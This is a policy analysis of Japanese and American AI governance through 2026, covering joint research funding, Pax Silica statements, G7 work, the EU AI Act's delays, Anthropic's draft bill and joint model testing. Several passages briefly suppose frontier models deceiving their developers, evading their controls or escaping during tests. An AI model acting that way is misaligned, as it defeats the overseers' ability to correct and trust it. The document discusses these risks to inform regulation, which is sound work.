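Before the Councils met in October 2026, the Japanese and American governments had committed money and laboratories to joint AI research and had twice promised to favour regulation that helps innovation. They had done far less to make their AI rules compatible. The Technology Prosperity Deal made interoperability a shared aim in 2025, but the main agreements that followed added little on the subject.

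### Money for research

Prime Minister Takaichi and President Trump met in Washington on 19 March 2026. Mullaney, the USJBC director, listed new agreements on AI, high-performance computing and quantum technology, and a Japanese commitment to build a secure, sovereign cloud platform for government data. Some advocates had hoped the commitment would mention American cloud suppliers. It did not, but Mullaney called it a constructive step. She did not mention AI governance.

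The larger research agreement came on 4 June. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to speed up science with AI and advanced computing. Each country plans to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from 12 of the department's national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions can use both countries' supercomputers. In one early project, Japanese institutes and American laboratories plan to develop laboratories that AI and robots can run on their own.

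This partnership provided much of the joint research that the Councils would request in October, but it will probably do little for AI governance. The teams work on quantum information, fusion, biotechnology, advanced materials, particle physics and automated laboratories. They do not work on testing AI systems, so the partnership is unlikely to give regulators a shared way to measure bias or reliability.

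Japan's share is about $100 million a year. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is 15 billion yen, roughly 14 times the AI governance funding in the government's draft budget for fiscal 2026.

### The June statement on AI opportunity

On 25 and 26 June, the US State Department hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other supplies that AI depends on. The governments of 35 countries and regions, including Japan, signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership there, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The United States also signed, as did India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign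 Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

The statement is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration, which Japan, the United States and five other countries signed in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the Declaration by August. The Declaration is about supply chains, investment and protecting sensitive technology. Its text, which Japan published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), has no clause on how governments should regulate AI.

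In the version of the June statement that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They also "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can test, deploy and scale secure and trusted AI. The statement does not criticise strict rules or ask any signatory to repeal one. Its wording is therefore milder than the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which described a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government with demanding AI laws could argue that they attract investment by providing legal certainty.

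Much of the rest of the statement matches what the Councils wanted, including joint research, reliable energy and private investment in data centres. But it contains nothing on the parts of their governance request about interoperability, international standards, or sorting AI systems by risk or use. Two governments can both favour innovation and still require different bias tests from the Osaka company. If a pro-growth policy led one of them to drop its test, the company would avoid duplicate work, but some applicants would lose a protection.

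The statement is also a weak commitment. Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Pax Silica* as a symbolic agreement on a shared vision. By August, American officials had drafted a letter telling all 35 signatories that they could not also take part in China's rival AI framework. Reuters saw the draft but could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the text would change. Kazakhstan had alarmed officials by joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework.

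If the United States insists on such a choice, it could complicate the Councils' request for international standards. Chinese experts take part in ISO and IEC committees, so a standard that many countries accept will often be partly Chinese work. The June statement does not prevent Japan from using such a standard. But officials who want to build a trusted group of AI suppliers may prefer standards written inside the group, which would be less useful to a Japanese company selling elsewhere in Asia.

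### Interoperability at the G7

Japan kept promoting the Hiroshima AI Process during the year, with mixed results. In April, Japan and France agreed in a joint statement on AI to promote international governance in line with the process, and set up a dialogue between senior officials. At their May meeting, the G7's digital ministers made commitments on AI safety (G7, 2026), and the G7 updated the process's reporting framework around the same time. But the texts G7 leaders issued at Évian in June did not mention the process (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

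In a declaration on protecting children online, the G7 leaders endorsed moving from isolated national regulations towards a harmonised, interoperable framework among advanced economies. The measures include AI systems suited to a child's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language. This use-based approach seems to be the closest the leaders came in 2026 to what the Councils would request. The framework would help a company that makes a tutoring app much more than one that sells recruitment software.

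### The October review of the Technology Prosperity Deal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, met Japan's science and technology minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, in Kyoto on 4 October to review the deal. The State Department released their joint statement the next day, two days before the Councils ratified their own. IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026) reported very different kinds of commitments.

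| Subject | What the governments agreed | Progress or money reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI standards | Hold more talks on AI and work towards best practices for industry standards | None |
| AI regulation | Promote trusted AI and a "pro-innovation regulatory environment" across the Indo-Pacific | The United States reaffirmed a $20 million pledge, and Japan intends to match it |
| Research | Work together on AI for robots, quantum technology, fusion, biotechnology and 6G | Eleven teams at work under the Genesis Mission, and a 1988 science agreement extended indefinitely |
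| Supply chains | Map suppliers for AI-driven robots, secure quantum supplies and study essential drug ingredients | The first drug ingredients chosen for analysis |

The commitment on standards mostly repeats the 2025 deal. It is also looser than the Councils wanted, because an industry standard need not be international. American companies could write a standard among themselves, and the two governments could promote it without a vote at ISO.

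The two governments promised to encourage a certain kind of regulation in other countries of the region, which could help Japanese and American exporters. They did not promise to accept each other's tests or documents. The most practical regulatory cooperation in IANS's account is on medicines, where the two countries' regulators have set up a platform for sharing information on advanced drug manufacturing. Medicines regulators approve products and have inspectors who need this information. No agency in either country approves AI systems in general, so it is less clear who would use a similar platform for AI.

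The governments were already acting on three of the Councils' four main requests, as summarized by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce: investment, technology cooperation and supply chains. On the fourth, AI governance, the position just before the conference was roughly as follows.

| Part of the AI request | Policy by 5 October 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperable | A joint aim since the 2025 deal | A timetable, an updated crosswalk and any legal recognition |
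| Based on risk | Voluntary guidance in both countries | A joint commitment |
| Based on use | Japan's voluntary guidelines | A joint commitment, and a matching list of uses |
| Grounded in international standards | Joint work on "industry standards", and Japanese guidance that encourages ISO/IEC standards | An agreed list of standards and a decision on their legal effect |

The Councils were therefore asking the governments to finish what they had already agreed to in principle. Only the reference to use was largely new to the joint agenda. The companies had probably settled most of their text before the review came out, so the overlap suggests similar thinking more than a reply to the review.

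### Why the review calls AI "super intelligence"

The joint statement uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for the whole field of artificial intelligence, a change that began in Washington a few weeks earlier. Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything.

In September, Trump told the United Nations that he was renaming AI. On 25 September the White House announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ITmedia NEWS's *トランプ大統領と習主席、AIを「超知能（SI）」と呼ぶことで合意* (2026). The two presidents also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for contact about incidents. On 4 October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a declaration on science in Kyoto, and the White House also used the new term for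 the declaration, according to Prokerala's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Kratsios led the initiative and met Furukawa in Kyoto the same day.

Japan most likely accepted the White House's preferred word in a joint text. The wording does not seem to have changed the substance. For example, "physical SI" in the review covers the robots and industrial machines that Japan's guidelines call "physical AI".

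The new name could still cause minor interoperability problems. Japan's AI Promotion Act and the NIST AI RMF both use "artificial intelligence", and a crosswalk of terms is only useful if officials keep using those terms. A literal reader might also think the two governments had agreed on standards for machines that exceed human ability, when the commitment covers ordinary industrial software as well. The Councils were still using "AI" two days later.

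### Japan's second AI Basic Plan

Japan revised its national AI plan about six months after adopting the first one. The government published a draft in June, and Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* lists cyberattacks among the draft's main concerns. Officials had in mind the rise of advanced models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. They proposed working more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers against misuse. They also planned to support technology for detecting AI-generated content, as part of a wider effort against false information.

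The draft went out for public comment before going to the Cabinet. The finished plan is dated 14 July 2026, so the government did not wait for the yearly review.

Use-based rules are hard to apply to cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank's security team or the criminals attacking the bank. A regulator can put "recruitment" on a list of uses and expect the Osaka company to file a risk assessment, but it can't expect criminals to file one. It is more practical to apply controls through the developer, which decides who gets access and which requests the model should refuse before anyone uses it.

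Japan has limited power over those decisions. Its AI Promotion Act sets no fines, and the developer that worried its officials is in the United States. Cooperation with foreign agencies and companies may be the best the government can do without a new law, but it leaves Japan dependent on what developers will share and on what the US government requires of them.

American officials had similar worries. At the June summit, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that the government saw AI's dangers mainly as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. In The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), he described a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, to protect partner countries from attack. He was also in charge of a summit that promoted pro-growth regulation. Both governments were thus watching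 what frontier models could do while generally favouring light rules.

### American law by September

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models. The government decides through a classified process which models the arrangement covers. Developers of those models can then give federal agencies access to them for up to 30 days before release. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

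The order does not specify what officials should do with the model during those 30 days, beyond deciding whether it belongs in the covered group. It also gives the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, while NIST only advises. That could weaken the link with Japan, whose AI Safety Institute has a partnership with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre has testing agreements with developers, including three it announced in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would connect to that work. If intelligence agencies do the most important tests in secret, the centre will have less to compare with its Japanese partner.

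Congress discussed a national AI law but had not passed one by September. In March, the president sent Congress a legislative framework, which Independent Women (2026) and other groups praised in a letter to members of Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft for discussion. Three Democrats who lead their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy replied that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Senators from both parties also backed a narrower bill on labelling AI-generated content.

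California's law on frontier models took effect in January, and Illinois later passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. California's law relies mainly on developers' own reports.

The Illinois law makes the patchwork of state rules worse for developers by adding another set of duties. It might also make interoperability easier, because companies that ask governments to recognise each other's checks need those checks to be credible. A regulator abroad has little reason to rely on a developer's own account, but it might accept an independent auditor's report if it trusts the auditor and knows what the audit covered.

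### A call for mandatory testing

Other governments wanted to go further than Japan or the United States. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, with enough access for qualified outside experts to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories also wanted governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They suggested that UN members consider a new international body to set standards and check compliance.

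Japan and the United States, the two governments the Councils were about to address, did not sign, so neither had joined the largest group then asking for common binding rules. China, India, France and the United Kingdom did not sign either. Japan's missing signature does not prove that it opposed the idea, because there are many possible reasons for not signing.

The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Singapore, Germany and the Netherlands, which all also belong to Pax Silica. These governments evidently saw no contradiction between working with the United States on AI supply chains and wanting compulsory tests. The Councils could easily have endorsed the part about common standards. The testing fits their request less well, because it would apply to models based on their abilities, regardless of how they are used.

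### The European Union's risk tiers and their postponement

The EU has had a binding general AI law, the AI Act, since 2024. The duties that apply to an AI system depend mainly on its use, which the Act sorts into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour; reading employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | A ban |
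| High risk | Ranking job applicants; judging who can have a loan; marking exams | Risk management, suitable data, technical records, human oversight, and a check before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic" risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

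The AI Act's four tiers are based on both risk and use, so the Councils' phrase "risk-based and use-based" would describe them quite accurately. The phrase describes how a government sorts AI systems, but the duties attached to each group can be light or heavy. Japan's guidelines and the AI Act both treat recruitment software as needing particular care, but the guidelines are voluntary, while a breach of the Act's high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

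In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, giving companies longer to prepare for some of the rules. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026.

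The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies were late, which bears directly on the Councils' request. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. This is about the strongest way to ground AI governance in standards. The European Commission argued that companies should not have to comply before the standards were ready.

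The postponement made sense for companies, particularly small ones that could not afford to prepare twice. It leaves job applicants worse off, because for another 16 months employers can rank them with software that nobody has checked against the new duties. Other European laws on discrimination and personal data still protect applicants.

### What Japanese and European companies asked for

Japanese companies have a similar forum with Europe, the Japan-EU Business Round Table. At its annual meeting in Brussels on 16 April 2026, the Round Table asked Japan and the EU to take the first steps towards mutual recognition of certain rules and standards, especially on cybersecurity and digital identity. This was a more definite request than interoperability. Its members offered the existing Japan-EU agreement on certifying telecommunications equipment as a model, and thought the governments could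 quickly assess whether it would suit other sectors, such as AI, medicines, biotechnology and semiconductors.

The telecommunications agreement covers equipment checks and does not change either side's requirements. A similar agreement on AI would let Japanese companies use a Japanese-speaking assessor in Japan, but they would still have to meet the full AI Act.

It would bring savings mainly to companies whose products an independent body has to examine. The Act lets suppliers of recruitment software carry out the check before sale themselves, so the Osaka company would have no outside certificate for anyone to recognise. European companies would gain little in return, because Japan does not require a general certificate for AI.

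The Round Table welcomed the EU's efforts to simplify its rules as a first step and asked for further simplification. It used "interoperability" only for digital formats such as product passports (electronic records that accompany goods), which is closer to how engineers use the word. It also urged Japan and the EU to fund their own AI technology and infrastructure, separately or together, to reduce their dependence on particular regions. This recommendation fits poorly with the Technology Prosperity Deal, in which Japan agreed to promote an AI ecosystem led by itself and the United States.

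The two business forums probably differ in ambition for legal reasons. The EU has one binding AI law and a single authority that can negotiate about it, so Japanese exporters can ask for recognition of a specific check. The United States has no single equivalent, because its binding rules on AI governance come largely from the states.

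## October to December 2026: what governments did after the statement

Neither government appears to have published a reply to the Councils' statement by 5 December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had written that the Councils looked forward to working with both governments on the recommendations. It is too early to treat the lack of a reply as a refusal, because JUBC handed the 2025 statement to Prime Minister Takaichi three months after that year's conference. On the same timetable, she would receive the 2026 statement in January 2027.

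Both governments took further steps on AI during this period, though nobody seems to have credited the Councils with any of them. Much of this activity concerned frontier models and supply chains, whereas the Councils' request is best suited to ordinary business software.

### The G7 discusses frontier models

The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October, with AI security as one of two topics. Japan and the United States took part. The meeting followed up one in Paris on 29 May, where ministers adopted a joint declaration, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). This time France, which held the presidency, issued only a chair's statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site, describes the statement based on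 the ministry's provisional translation.

France's statement separates the risks of frontier models that come from security problems and unintended behaviour, which could lead to people losing control of a model, from those that come from malicious users seeking help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Ministers discussed what developers could do about both kinds of risk at every stage, including before release.

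The meeting brought Japanese and American policy slightly closer. According to the chair's statement, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. That could lead to a common incident report, and California's frontier law already lets the state accept a federal version. But a chair's statement is a weaker commitment than a declaration that every minister adopts, and cooperation by developers would be voluntary.

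The G7 now handles AI security through four groups, covering digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. Ministers considered adding a high-level group to coordinate them but did not decide to. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had been more ambitious in September, when he said he had talked to his counterparts about a new AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

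France's statement instead recommends using existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, OECD work, and ISO and IEC standards. As 春夏冬 points out, this suits Japan because it can contribute a process it already runs. But the statement also lists two European standards organisations, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, and does not rank any of the organisations it names, so it gives companies little help in deciding which international standard to follow.

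Participation in the reporting framework has grown, from 25 organisations in March to 31 that had answered its revised version by 2 October. The number from Japan fell from nine to seven, or from 36% to 23% of the total. Some companies may not have answered the new version yet, but developers elsewhere seem to be taking more interest.

### Japan begins to review its AI law

Japan's new AI and digital reform council held its first meeting on 22 October. There, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara asked Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister who had reviewed the Technology Prosperity Deal with Kratsios, to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws and to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute. He gave no deadline for either task, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理* (春夏冬, 2026).

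The council's first priority is to spread AI through the economy, with governance to follow. It plans an interim report on the spread of AI by the end of the year. Furukawa told members that a working group would study the AI law, and the government hopes to settle the remaining issues around June 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026).

For ordinary uses of AI, the government is leaning towards lighter rules. Furukawa's discussion paper favours learning from trials over setting uniform rules in advance. The health ministry, for instance, is considering whether to let one doctor read images from public health screening, instead of the minimum of two now required. According to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, a separate regulatory reform council has begun discussing which rules hold back AI and self-driving vehicles,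 and its recommendations are due around May 2027. An American company selling image-reading software might gain customers from such changes, even if Japan still did not recognise its American approval.

The Japanese government may do more about the most advanced systems. The discussion paper raises the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself rapidly, and asks whether Japan should have its own way of tracking what advanced models can do. Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor on the council, wants developers to give the government information, including reports that have a legal basis. His idea would bring Japanese law closer to California's and New York's, but further from the voluntary arrangement Trump set up in June.

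The review could therefore bring Japan's rules closer to those of some American states, but not to US federal rules. The draft principles also warn against depending too heavily on particular countries or companies for the foundations of AI. Japan could still work with American suppliers, but the warning limits how far it is likely to build its policy around them.

### Agreements with other partners

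On 28 October, Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI and work towards an AI summit in Japan. News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* mentions no commitment on rules. The dialogue does not include the United States, so it does not directly advance the Councils' request. If anything, it could draw Japan towards Europe, since Germany applies the EU's AI Act and joined the September call for compulsory testing of frontier models.

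Three days later, Japan, the United States, Australia and India announced more than $85 million to help people in the Indo-Pacific access reliable AI services. *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes the funding but mentions no change to any country's rules.

The San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on supply chain security, has more to do with regulation. Ten countries, including Japan and the United States, signed it on 15 November at a Pax Silica meeting. It sets out a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and the signatories promise to strengthen enforcement of their national policies for protecting them. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

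The two countries' rules on technology protection may well grow more alike. If both governments classify the same chipmaking equipment as sensitive, a company can give both the same explanation of how it controls who gets it. However, the declaration creates no treaty-like obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories also had China in mind, according to Jiji Press (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026). A working group with that purpose may not spend much time on how to test recruitment software.

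The declaration bears on the Councils' preference for use-based rules. Its signatories judge a technology partly by the military or intelligence advantage that a hostile actor would gain by stealing it. The weights of a frontier model seem to meet that test, whatever customers use the model for. The United States had already restricted some of Anthropic's models on similar grounds in June. The National reported that, according to the company, the Commerce Department had spoken of a risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands.

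### American proposals for frontier models

In early October, investors and AI founders in San Francisco welcomed Trump's calls for the industry to police itself on safety, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic was asking Congress for a binding law. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October.

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that this language resembles California's.

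Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the government would have to show a court that catastrophe was imminent, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic stood by the proposals in general, but conceded that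 the wording on overriding state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

The word "imminent" in the draft could keep the bill from applying until someone puts a model to dangerous use, even though the bill is supposed to deal with dangerous abilities. If an evaluator found that a model could break into power companies' control systems before any attacker had it, the developer could argue that the danger was serious but not imminent. By the time somebody planned an attack, the developer might have released the model to millions of people.

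Even a weak federal law would give Japan a single set of American rules to deal with on the subjects where it replaced state laws. If Japan later wanted to rely on American evaluations, it would also know which department kept the list of evaluators. Unless evaluators were licensed, though, Japanese officials could infer little about their competence from the list.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause.

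The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before its work shapes its successor. If a model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive its developers, it could pass that fault on through the code and training data it produces. Sixty days may be too short to find a subtle fault, but it gives people some time to look. The rule would need a workable definition of "much stronger", or developers could release many small improvements and never trigger it.

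*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He objects that large companies can shape rules in ways that hurt their rivals. An established developer can more easily pay for evaluators and withstand a two-month delay than a new one can. That is a good reason to exempt small developers and keep Anthropic from writing the tests, but it does not show that the risks are imaginary.

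Amodei and USJBC's chair, David Goeckeler, make similar observations about the speed of AI. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to a tree so slow that it takes a day to say hello, while AI models had learned in four years to write most of the code at major AI companies. Goeckeler's answer to that speed was more cooperation between Japan and the US, whereas Amodei wants governments to have legal powers over AI developers.

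### The Paris Call

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Neither Japan nor the United States is on the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies signed, including the American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also signed. It had taken part in the G7's June gathering of AI companies, according to Japan Herald's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*.

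The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, using shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to set up a public collection that could include testing methods and results. This is a practical form of interoperability, because if a Canadian and a French institute describe their tests under the same headings, a regulator can at least see whether they measured the same thing.

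The declaration also commits companies to complying with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A country could apparently satisfy this wording by recognising a foreign or international standard instead of writing its own. But the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and companies accept outside evaluation only "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

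Japan does not appear to have publicly explained its absence. It may have preferred to work through the G7, where three weeks earlier its communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, had called the Hiroshima process a common foundation for AI governance. The Paris signatories cite that process among their starting points, so Japan could easily support much of the text. The declaration is still open to new signatures, but if Japan signed without the United States, its policy on frontier models would then be closer to France's and Canada's than to Washington's.

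### Whether to regulate uses or models

The Councils asked for governance based on how a model is used, while Anthropic, Amodei and the Paris signatories all start from what a model can do. The case for the Councils' approach is that the same model can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. A regulator can't tell from the computing power used to train a model whether the Osaka company's software will shortlist fewer women. If a regulator delays a model for everybody because a few hackers might misuse it, translators and hospitals have to wait too.

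Supporters of use-based rules can also point out that computing thresholds go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models that need little computing to train and cover large ones that have become ordinary. Many governments are also wary of burdening innovation. In September, G20 ministers, including Japan's, called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder it, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026).

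Cyberattacks remain the hardest case for this approach because attackers will not comply with a requirement to assess risks. Criminal law can punish an attacker afterwards, but that helps little if the attacker is abroad or has already shut down a hospital. Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. For example, thieves could copy its weights, or it could escape its developer's control during a test. A law that begins with a list of products does not clearly cover either event.

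A good reply to this is that defenders need the same abilities. Controls can allow for that by giving vetted security teams access to a model first and delaying wider release until they have fixed the worst flaws. This works only while the ability is rare. If anyone can download a model equally good at finding flaws, holding back one more mostly inconveniences defenders.

So the disagreement depends partly on how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do and how long others will take to match it, both of which testing could settle. If the model adds a lot and others will need several months to match it, the case for rules on models is strong. If it adds little, its developer should be free to release it, and regulators should focus on the products.

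Cost also points in different directions for different dangers. Suppose 500 companies build products on one model, and a proper test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks costs 100 million yen. One test by the developer would serve all of them, whereas 500 separate tests would cost 50 billion yen and mostly repeat each other. Bias is different. The developer cannot test in advance how the Osaka company's software will rank applicants for nursing jobs, because the result depends on the company's instructions and the applicants' files. (These figures are invented.)

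A government can combine the two approaches by giving each duty to whoever can deal with the danger first.

| Danger | Who can act first | Possible duty | What Japan and the United States could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons | Developer | Test before release, protect the weights and limit access if necessary | Test methods and results |
| Loss of control during development | Developer | Limit internal use and report incidents | A common incident report |
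| An AI agent with too much access to a company's systems | Company that builds or runs the agent | Restrict permissions and keep logs | Security standards |
| Unfair ranking of job applicants | Software provider and employer | Test the finished product | A way to measure bias |

Little in this arrangement would be new in principle. The EU's AI Act already has duties at both levels, and Japan's guidelines and the Paris Call make responsibility depend on a company's role. Japan, however, has no binding version of the arrangement.

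The boundary between the levels would cause some trouble, because a model might pass its developer's tests and become dangerous only when another company connects it to hacking tools and lets it work unattended. Japan's reform council is considering how to make whole AI agent systems safe, including their permissions, guardrails and audit logs, and this work would help. A sensible rule would require a company to test again if it adds an ability the developer did not test.

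Amodei's proposed wait shows that regulating uses and regulating models are less distinct than the debate suggests. Helping to build the next frontier model is itself a use, so a government could list it as a high-risk use. The wait would apply only to that use, so it would not affect hospitals or translators. But regulators would still have to test the model to measure whether it was much stronger than the last one.

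RYT9's report does not make clear whether the Councils meant to exclude all duties on models. Companies that buy models would have reason to accept a few, because they would get test results they could not produce themselves. The Osaka company would face no new duty unless it trained a frontier model or added dangerous abilities to one.

### What joint testing would add

The Technology Prosperity Deal already commits the Japanese and American AI institutes to work together on measurement, but they do not appear to have announced a programme of joint tests since the Councils met. A partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October could serve as a model. Under it, their institutes will share information on frontier risks, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work together on technical standards (British Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*,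 2026).

Joint testing would first show whether two institutes' results mean the same thing. In a hypothetical test, each institute has a model attempt 50 simulated cyberattacks of similar difficulty, and both countries require extra safeguards if the model succeeds at more than half.

| Test | Successful attacks | Success rate | Range after allowing for chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 74% |
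| Japanese institute | 24 of 50 | 48% | 34% to 62% |
| Combined | 54 of 100 | 54% | 44% to 64% |

The developer would need safeguards in the United States but not in Japan, even though chance could explain the difference between the two results. Combining the results narrows the range, but the true rate could still be above or below 50%. If the true success rate were 54%, the institutes would need about 600 attacks to be reasonably sure that it was above 50%, so sharing the work of writing and running them would considerably reduce the effort.

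The institutes would also have to use the same set-up, because a model that can search the internet and try each attack ten times will usually do better than one with a single attempt and no tools. If the American institute allowed ten attempts and the Japanese institute one, adding more attacks would only make the misleading difference in their results look more certain.

Japan would probably gain the most from such a programme, because most of the models that worry its officials come from American developers. Japan's institute could see test results before a model's release and could contribute tests in Japanese, since safeguards may work less well in Japanese than in English. American developers would benefit if one round of testing satisfied both governments.

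Secrecy is likely to be the main obstacle. The most useful results would show exactly how a model attacks a system, and Trump's June order put security agencies in the lead, which may not want to share them. The two institutes could start with results that reveal less, such as success rates and how the test was set up. As with the crosswalks, even a perfect joint test would have no legal effect until a regulator agreed to rely on it.
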